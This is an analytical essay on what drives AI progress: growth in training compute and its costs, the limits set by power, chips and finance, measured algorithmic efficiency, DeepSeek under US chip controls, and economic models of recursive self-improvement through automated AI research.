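According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models. The fivefold rate compounds to roughly a 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, the number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Measured in doublings, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for a quarter.

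Training compute rises fivefold a year while the cost of training rises about 3.5-fold, so a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If firms had kept spending per run at its 2020 level, six years of cheaper computing would have raised training compute eight- or ninefold instead of 10,000-fold. Business investment, which pays for more chips and longer runs, therefore accounts for most of the growth in compute. Its share may be even larger, because chipmakers' sales also fund the research that makes computing cheaper.

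Making training runs longer can't contribute much more. Suppose that better chips, bigger budgets and better methods together increase a firm's training pace tenfold each year, roughly the rate that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), but that the firm can't upgrade a run once it has started. If it wants a model by the end of December, it could start in January and get twelve months of work at January's pace. Starting in July would give it six months at about three times that pace, equivalent to 19 months at January's pace. Starting in October would give it the equivalent of 17. The best length is about five months, and a longer run would get less done by the deadline because it would start at a slower pace. Epoch AI expects that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless firms add chips faster to make up for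 it.

### What a training run costs

Bengio and colleagues estimated that computing for the largest training runs cost about $500 million each in early 2026, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Their forecast fits the trend of 3.5-fold growth a year, which would raise the cost from $500 million to $1.75 billion after one year and about $6 billion after two.

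Many leading models cost much less. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less, and that outsiders usually overestimated the compute. At the prices in the earlier example, such a run costs less than $170 million. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which Mollick says Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The fivefold yearly trend is therefore less certain for recent models, since the companies keep most of the figures secret and Epoch AI has little data from after early 2025.

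One training run is also a small part of a company's computing bill. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Diminishing returns and the supply of text

Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that the largest training runs could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 without hitting a hard limit in energy, chips or data. If α is 0.093, that increase would remove about 36 per cent of the reducible error. Under the scaling law, extra compute never stops helping, but each further improvement costs more than the one before, and investors may stop paying while more compute would still help.

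Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that the leading firms' advantage will eventually shrink because their extra spending buys less and less. They compare a firm whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with someone who always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from better chips and methods. In their model, the gap in prediction error is widest after about three years if α is 0.155, and after about ten years if α is 0.057. Their comparison of real models with a similar number of parameters was inconclusive. They also doubt that the argument applies to models that learn from their own attempts at tasks, which can acquire skills that are rare or absent in human writing.

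Text could run short sooner. If parameters and text grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, using five times the compute requires about 2.2 times as much text. Training datasets have actually grown at a similar rate, about 2.5-fold a year, but the supply of good text written by people doesn't grow that fast. Kaplan and colleagues noticed in 2020 that their equations contradicted each other at very large scales, because the improvement predicted from added compute exceeded what the text could support. Genewein and colleagues think firms may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through trial and error. The gains from reinforcement learning make this plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but experts disagree about other subjects.

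### Power, chips and finance in 2026

According to a calculator on a Stanford course page, electricity is the tightest limit on the growth of AI infrastructure. The calculation assumes that infrastructure can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, with power growing 15 per cent a year and chip production 45 per cent. But AI companies can take power from other users or build their own supply. The power drawn by OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

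Electricity is a tighter limit in smaller countries. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. The United States and China can supply that amount more easily.

Construction time also slows growth. A data centre with more than 100,000 chips usually takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI, though xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built one in 122 days. A gigawatt site can take three years. Firms must therefore order computing power before they know whether customers will want it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic had too little capacity, which left paying customers with usage limits and outages.

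Chips are in short supply too. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers with the most computing power were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could still grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share, but not for long. If two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they use each year while the total triples, they will have more than 80 per cent within five years.

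The Information reports a different view, that capital is the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and a projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply a cost of about $7 trillion. But it discussed the problem with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that are much smaller than Amazon or Google and may well find it harder to borrow.

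Anthropic got others to pay for most of its equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A separate company borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion carries 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders provided another $4.5 billion without this promise but demanded 8.5 per cent, partly because they would be repaid last.

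Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit. The rise in chip rental prices supports this, because a shortage of money would have reduced demand and lowered prices. In 2026 the supply of installed chips was the tighter limit, at least for the leading companies. However, Anthropic's loans depended on the credit of Broadcom and Google, and neither can guarantee an unlimited amount.

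Finance could become the first limit within a few years. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry does the same. Even with cheaper chips, capital spending would have to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

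## How far better algorithms depend on spending

Firms can also get more out of the computing power they already have, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If these discoveries require little spending, AI could keep improving after investors stop paying for larger data centres. If researchers need more and more compute to find and use them, better algorithms also depend partly on investment.

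### How to measure an improvement in algorithms

Suppose one firm needs 10^25 FLOP to train a model that scores 80 per cent on a test, and a year later another firm reaches the same score with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen fivefold. The gain includes the effect of better training text, so the term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

The simplest way to estimate the yearly rate is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that these lines often pass through only a few models and can give absurd results, in one case a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

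Researchers can instead fit one equation to many models at once. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* did this for 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The often-quoted "three times a year" comes from this work, which covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The equation also assumes, falsely, that all laboratories had equally good methods on any date. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

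Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of prediction error. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and related it to training compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's models, each trained with a single recipe, was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a firm would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute each year. This result depends heavily on k. Using the k from one of Meta's families gives a gain of fourfold a year, while using another's gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

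Anson Ho, who led that study and wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates the gain at about tenfold a year once reinforcement learning is included. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, and calls the evidence shoddy.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Firms that are catching up can copy published methods or train a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), so these figures are a poor guide to how fast the leading firms advance.

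### Dividing the credit

The compute used in training grows about fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the two gains multiply, and a firm can do what would have taken twelve times the previous year's compute with the old methods. A fourfold increase is two doublings and a threefold increase is about 1.6, so algorithms account for 44 per cent of the doublings.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Algorithms' share of progress |
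|---|---|---|
| 3 times | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 44% |
| 6 times | Test results of the most capable models | 56% |
| 10 times | All training, including reinforcement learning | 62% |

*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a review for AI forecasters, also gives a figure of about half. But these percentages only divide up a measured gain and do not predict how much progress would slow if firms cut spending on compute.

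Part of the growth in compute resulted from better algorithms. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in 2017. OpenAI's *AI and compute* attributes most of this rise to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and to firms' willingness to pay for the chips. Between 2014 and 2016, adding chips to a training run soon stopped helping, so a larger budget would have bought little until researchers solved that problem. The accounting nevertheless counts the whole increase as compute.

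It errs in the opposite direction when researchers use compute to discover better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model of AI progress in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and progress is proportional to the growth of compute. The paper measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

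Halving the growth of firms' compute, from two doublings a year to one, would slow progress by 28 per cent if algorithms supply 44 per cent of progress and keep improving at the same rate. It would slow progress by half if algorithms slow down along with compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. It is not possible to tell from the historical data which assumption is right, because compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Steady growth also made Moore's law and Wright's law hard to tell apart.

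### The transformer

The most important algorithm in this period was the transformer, which eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017). Earlier language models relied on a design called long short-term memory, or LSTM, which the computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads a text one fragment at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It can lose details from far back in the text, and it cannot process the thousandth fragment until it has finished the first 999.

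A transformer compares each fragment directly with the earlier ones. In "the potter opened the kiln because it was smoking", the network might interpret "it" by giving "kiln" 70 per cent of the weight, "potter" 20 per cent and the other words the rest. It then combines information from those words in the same proportions. Training adjusts how the network calculates the weights. This operation, called attention, came from earlier university research on translation.

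During training, a computer can make all these comparisons at once, which suits graphics chips. Long texts need far more computation, since 1,000 fragments form about 500,000 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. But training can spread the comparisons efficiently across thousands of chips, which is hard to do with an LSTM.

Google wanted better translation software, so its work on the transformer had a commercial purpose from the start. The discovery did not need a large budget. Training the largest model in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" took three and a half days on eight chips. Google also published the method, so its rivals could use it without paying for the research.

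### Improvements that grow with scale

The work behind the "three times a year" figure implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions account for that gain. They trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half the compute.

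Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7 times, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, they found a saving of only 7.9 times. The total rises to about 76 times with other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture of experts, a design that saves compute by using only part of the model for each fragment. The historical record seems to show a saving about 290 times larger than these inventions achieve in small models.

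Their explanation is that some inventions are scale-dependent improvements, which save more compute the more a firm uses. Suppose an old method needs 100 times the compute to halve its reducible error, a new method needs only 10 times, and the two perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP.

| Compute used with new method | Reducible error remaining | Compute old method would need | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
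| 10^16 | 100% | 10^16 | None |
| 10^17 | 50% | 10^18 | 10 times |
| 10^18 | 25% | 10^20 | 100 times |
| 10^19 | 12.5% | 10^22 | 1,000 times |

Only the compute budget differs between rows; the new method is the same. A laboratory limited to 10^16 FLOP would see no reason to adopt it.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching a high error and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. They estimated its advantage at about 77 times for the amounts of compute typical of 2017 and 352 times for those of 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and training text, which also matters more in larger runs, contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other improvements contribute about 2.6. Multiplying these by the 2023 figure gives a total gain of roughly 3,360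 times. Counted in doublings, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the transformer and the Hoffmann correction, the two changes that depend on scale.

If this is right, the measured yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects growing budgets. If a firm trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year and only increases its budget, the design's efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Developers without growing budgets gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

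Scale-dependent improvements are also harder to find without money, because a small experiment can miss them. Some methods might even do worse than existing ones in small tests and better only in large, expensive ones.

But the experiments were very small. Epoch AI points out that they used at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for LSTMs, so extending the results to the largest models of the time meant extrapolating across about five powers of ten. Over that range, small changes in the measured slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. In an earlier version, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. When they varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs,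 which may exaggerate the transformer's advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author partly fill that gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with every combination of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections released between 2019 and 2025. Better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains overlapped, so the newest recipe and the newest text together cut compute by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 expected from multiplying the two.

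Patel and his co-author think work on model design contributed mainly by letting firms use much more compute without training breaking down, and they do not conclude that it mattered less. Better text also costs money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how a firm could separate its efficiency gains from the effect of a bigger compute budget. In his invented example, a firm trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To exclude the effect of the bigger budget, the firm could train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP.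 If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at the 2025 budget is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the difference to be small because he thinks firms compare their methods every few months, before compute has grown much. Firms haven't published the data that would confirm this.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In late 2026 both companies published figures that were previously unavailable to outsiders. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company could remain among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that.

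This claim covers something different from Gundlach and colleagues' result, although the two seem to conflict. Gundlach and colleagues studied the first stage of training up to 2023, while Kaplan was describing finished models, including the effects of reinforcement learning. A run just under 10^26 FLOP is also thousands of times larger than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues used to represent 2023, so Anthropic would already be getting most of the benefit of scale-dependent improvements.

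Kaplan has seen data that no outsider has, but Anthropic has a stake in the subject. It wants American laws to apply to models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, instead of 10^26. Low compute figures for its own models support that case, though the change would bring more of those models under regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

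METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's researchers guessed that the cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

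OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3, released about two months apart in 2025, show how much training methods can matter. GPT-4.5 had the lower prediction error, yet o3 had the higher capability score. Ho and colleagues' independent scores also put o3 ahead, by about nine months of progress at the usual rate. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same prediction error, but their capability scores rose from 130 to about 133 and then to 140.5.

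OpenAI had spent heavily on making GPT-4.5 larger, but it built o3 by applying reinforcement learning to the older GPT-4o. This is a success for a better method, but reinforcement learning also uses compute, because the model has to attempt each problem many times to produce good attempts that can be rewarded. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to this later training and the growing amount of compute behind it. Models like o3 also work through a problem at length before answering, so each answer costs more. The comparison would be fairer if GPT-4.5 had received the same reinforcement learning, and it might then have beaten o3.

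The prediction error of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, by contrast, attributed this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the error had hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a temporary dip with the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through training after the first stage. Together with Anthropic's figures, this is good evidence that capability can rise for years without much larger first-stage training runs. But the companies' total spending on compute was rising quickly throughout.

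### What it costs to find a better algorithm

A laboratory can't know in advance which ideas will work, so it tries many in small models and repeats the promising ones in larger models. Suppose it tests 200 ideas at 0.5 per cent of the compute of its final training run, 20 at 5 per cent and two at 50 per cent. Each round uses as much compute as the final run, so the experiments together use three times as much. If the best ideas can be identified only at large scale, the later rounds matter most, and they are the hardest to pay for.

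Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models. A much smaller share went to the final training of the models it released.

Anthropic's spending shows a similar gap. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $170 million. Even ten such runs in three months would cost less than a fifth of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, so the share spent on experiments is unknown. Epoch AI finds that the company's quarterly spending had grown about 90-fold since 2023, when it spent $433 million in the whole year. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

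Anthropic has published one breakdown of its research computing, for the week of 13–20 July 2026. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* reports that safety received about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for work led by AI. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) gives the same range. These figures separate safety from other research, but not experiments from final training, so they don't show how much Anthropic spends on finding better algorithms.

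Individual discoveries can still be cheap. Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. That much compute would cost about $3,000 at the prices above. About half would also have been possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The compute required for the more demanding innovations doubled each year.

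This suggests that a sharp cut in research budgets would slow the discovery of algorithms without stopping it. But Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, as Project Hindsight did with its events, and the other half might include the most important ones. The count also covers only methods that companies have made public.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

In October 2022 the US government banned the sale of the best AI chips to China. Chinese developers had skilled researchers and often plenty of money, but could not freely buy those chips. The founder of DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, said in 2024 that its problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. The ban is therefore a rare test of what researchers can achieve when compute is scarce.

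DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the US export controls, and its main weakness was the slow connection between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that set aside part of each chip to manage this traffic while the rest kept calculating. They also used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters process each fragment of text. Hicks's theory of induced innovation predicts that people will economise on what has become scarce, as these engineers did.

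By the usual rule of thumb, training V3 on 14.8 trillion fragments took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. That model was released five months before V3 and was no better on most tests. Even if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the compute needed would fall only 2.6-fold in five months. Part of the difference arose because Meta chose a plain design that used all 405 billion parameters for every fragment.

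DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, which many news reports took as the cost of inventing the model. The company said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the price of buying the chips, since DeepSeek calculated the cost as if it had rented them for $2 an hour each.

DeepSeek also benefited from following others. Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models from seven to ten months earlier, and that its lower cost was roughly in line with the normal trend. He runs a competitor and supports the chip controls, but later evidence also suggests that Chinese firms benefit greatly from American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese firms are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.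 They distil American models, adopt methods that others have already proved, and train on similar data and tasks. Some also use smuggled American chips, so compute was never as scarce as the controls were meant to make it.

Scarcity produced useful inventions, and firms elsewhere could adopt those that DeepSeek published, but it has not put Chinese developers ahead. Their position resembles that of Bush's nineteenth-century America, which advanced quickly by using discoveries made in Europe. The effects of the controls don't show how fast AI would improve if every developer had only DeepSeek's compute budget and there were no leaders to learn from.

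### What the Bio Anchors forecast got wrong

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, usually known as Bio Anchors. She used the human brain, and in one case the whole of evolution, to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then forecast when somebody could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

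The assumptions can already be checked, although it is too early to check the date. Cotra assumed that the biggest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Bengio and colleagues estimated the figure at about $500 million for early 2026, so investors had spent no more on a single run than she expected.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, which would reduce it four- to eightfold in six years. At the measured rates of three and six times a year, the reduction over six years would be about 700-fold and 47,000-fold. The gap is too large to ignore, although the comparison is inexact because the measured rates are for abilities that models already have, and Cotra was forecasting one that nobody had yet achieved.

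Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method in 2021, arguing that AI would not use compute the way brains do and that researchers would find entirely different routes to it. The size of the error supports him on the importance of algorithms. It does not show that those algorithms came without investment, because Cotra tracked the cost of one final training run and assumed that methods would improve over time. By 2024, OpenAI was spending several times the cost of such a run on research computing a year.

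## What happens when AI does AI research

By late 2026, AI models were doing part of the work to find better algorithms. If each new model speeds up work on the next one, AI might keep improving with much less new investment. I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965, and AI companies now call it recursive self-improvement.

### The research loop and the economic loop

In the research loop, a better model helps researchers find a better algorithm, which then produces an even better model from the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats the models as additional research staff, whose effective number grows as they become faster and more capable.

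In the economic loop, a better model earns more revenue, the company spends that revenue on chips, and the chips make the next model better. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Investors speed up this loop by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

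The economic loop stops if nobody buys more chips. Whether the research loop also stops depends on its strength. A strength of 0.6 means that when efficiency rises by 1 per cent, the resulting models help researchers raise it by a further 0.6 per cent. Suppose a company's staff and computers stop growing at a time when algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year. If twice the research effort produces discoveries twice as fast, and ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, efficiency then develops as follows:

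| Years after inputs stop growing | No help from AI | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 27 | 217 |

At 0.6, AI nearly doubles what researchers achieve in three years, but progress still slows. At 1, progress continues at the old pace. At 1.2, it accelerates, and the equation reaches infinity after about four and a half years. AI servers last about six years, so in that case the company would hardly need to replace its equipment before the explosion, let alone add to it.

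### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay constant. They apply Jones's equation to AI and find that this happens when:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

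The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across existing models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score the same way more compute does, so the third term is 6.5.

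Hardly any data exist on the middle term, so they worked out how large it would have to be. The product 1 × 6.5 × x exceeds 1 when x is above about 0.15, so each additional index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

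The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

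Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Their condition for a self-sustaining loop may not be met even when machines do all the research. Good, by contrast, thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The threefold yearly gain in efficiency comes from the first stage of training up to 2023. Other estimates of algorithmic progress move the threshold a long way, if research effort still triples each year:

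| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (large models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (value used) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents (AI programs that write and test software on their own) had grown 100-fold in six months.

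The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. The calculation combines what staff said about Claude Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8, a different model. More importantly, people's work is only one part of research effort. If it is a third of the cost and computing is the rest, making people four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

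The fourfold gain itself is also doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets it as AI helping as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls that very unlikely. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Other measurements of productivity also have problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the extra code implies researchers' output has more than doubled, provided its quality has not fallen, though some of his colleagues disagree.

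A controlled trial would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found that it could no longer run a reliable one. In its first trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower. When METR repeated the work with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the results probably left out those who expected to gain most.

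The latest of the 16 points is also probably worth more than the average one, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Together, these uncertainties are large enough that the research loop could be on either side of the threshold, though most of the direct evidence on productivity puts it below.

The condition also treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this absurdly implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If this assumption is wrong, running more copies of today's models will contribute less to the loop than making each model more capable.

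### Adding revenue and investment

The calculation so far holds compute constant. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (April 2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, lets compute grow. It uses a table of everything that accumulates, such as efficiency, chips and data. Each entry gives the percentage by which 1 per cent more of one item speeds up additions to another. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly all the feedback loops together magnify an improvement, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

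For AI companies, Cunningham and colleagues reduce this to a sum:

research loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research computing > 1

The loops can therefore produce explosive growth together even if each would fade alone. For example, if the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the other two terms are 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how strong the economic loop would have to be. With the research loop at 0.6, spending on training compute could supply the missing 0.4 by itself if each index point raised the company's revenue by about 6 per cent (0.4 ÷ 6.5). Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier. At 6 per cent a point, that growth would have required more than 40 points, but its models gained only 16 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

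This makes Anthropic's economic loop look easily strong enough, but it attributes all of the company's growth to better models. Some of the growth came from chips that investors paid for and from customers who were just starting to use AI. Anthropic can also outbid other buyers for scarce chips, whereas the whole industry can expand only as fast as factories and power stations allow.

Across the economy, the loop still looks weak. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

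If the research loop stays below 1 and revenue makes up the difference, AI progress could accelerate while still depending on investment. The acceleration would end when customers stopped increasing their spending or companies could no longer use the money to get more chips.

### Whether research will run short of chips

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and experiments already took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If AI supplies far more research labour but the number of chips stays the same, chips may become the bottleneck.

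The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution between them). The table shows how much research output grows when only labour increases, if labour starts as a third of the cost of research and compute as two-thirds.

| Increase in research labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3 times |
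| 100 times | 1.5 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 times | 10 times | 126 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output by only 50%, because the additional researchers don't have enough chips to run their experiments. If the elasticity is 2, researchers can make up for the shortage by choosing their experiments more carefully.

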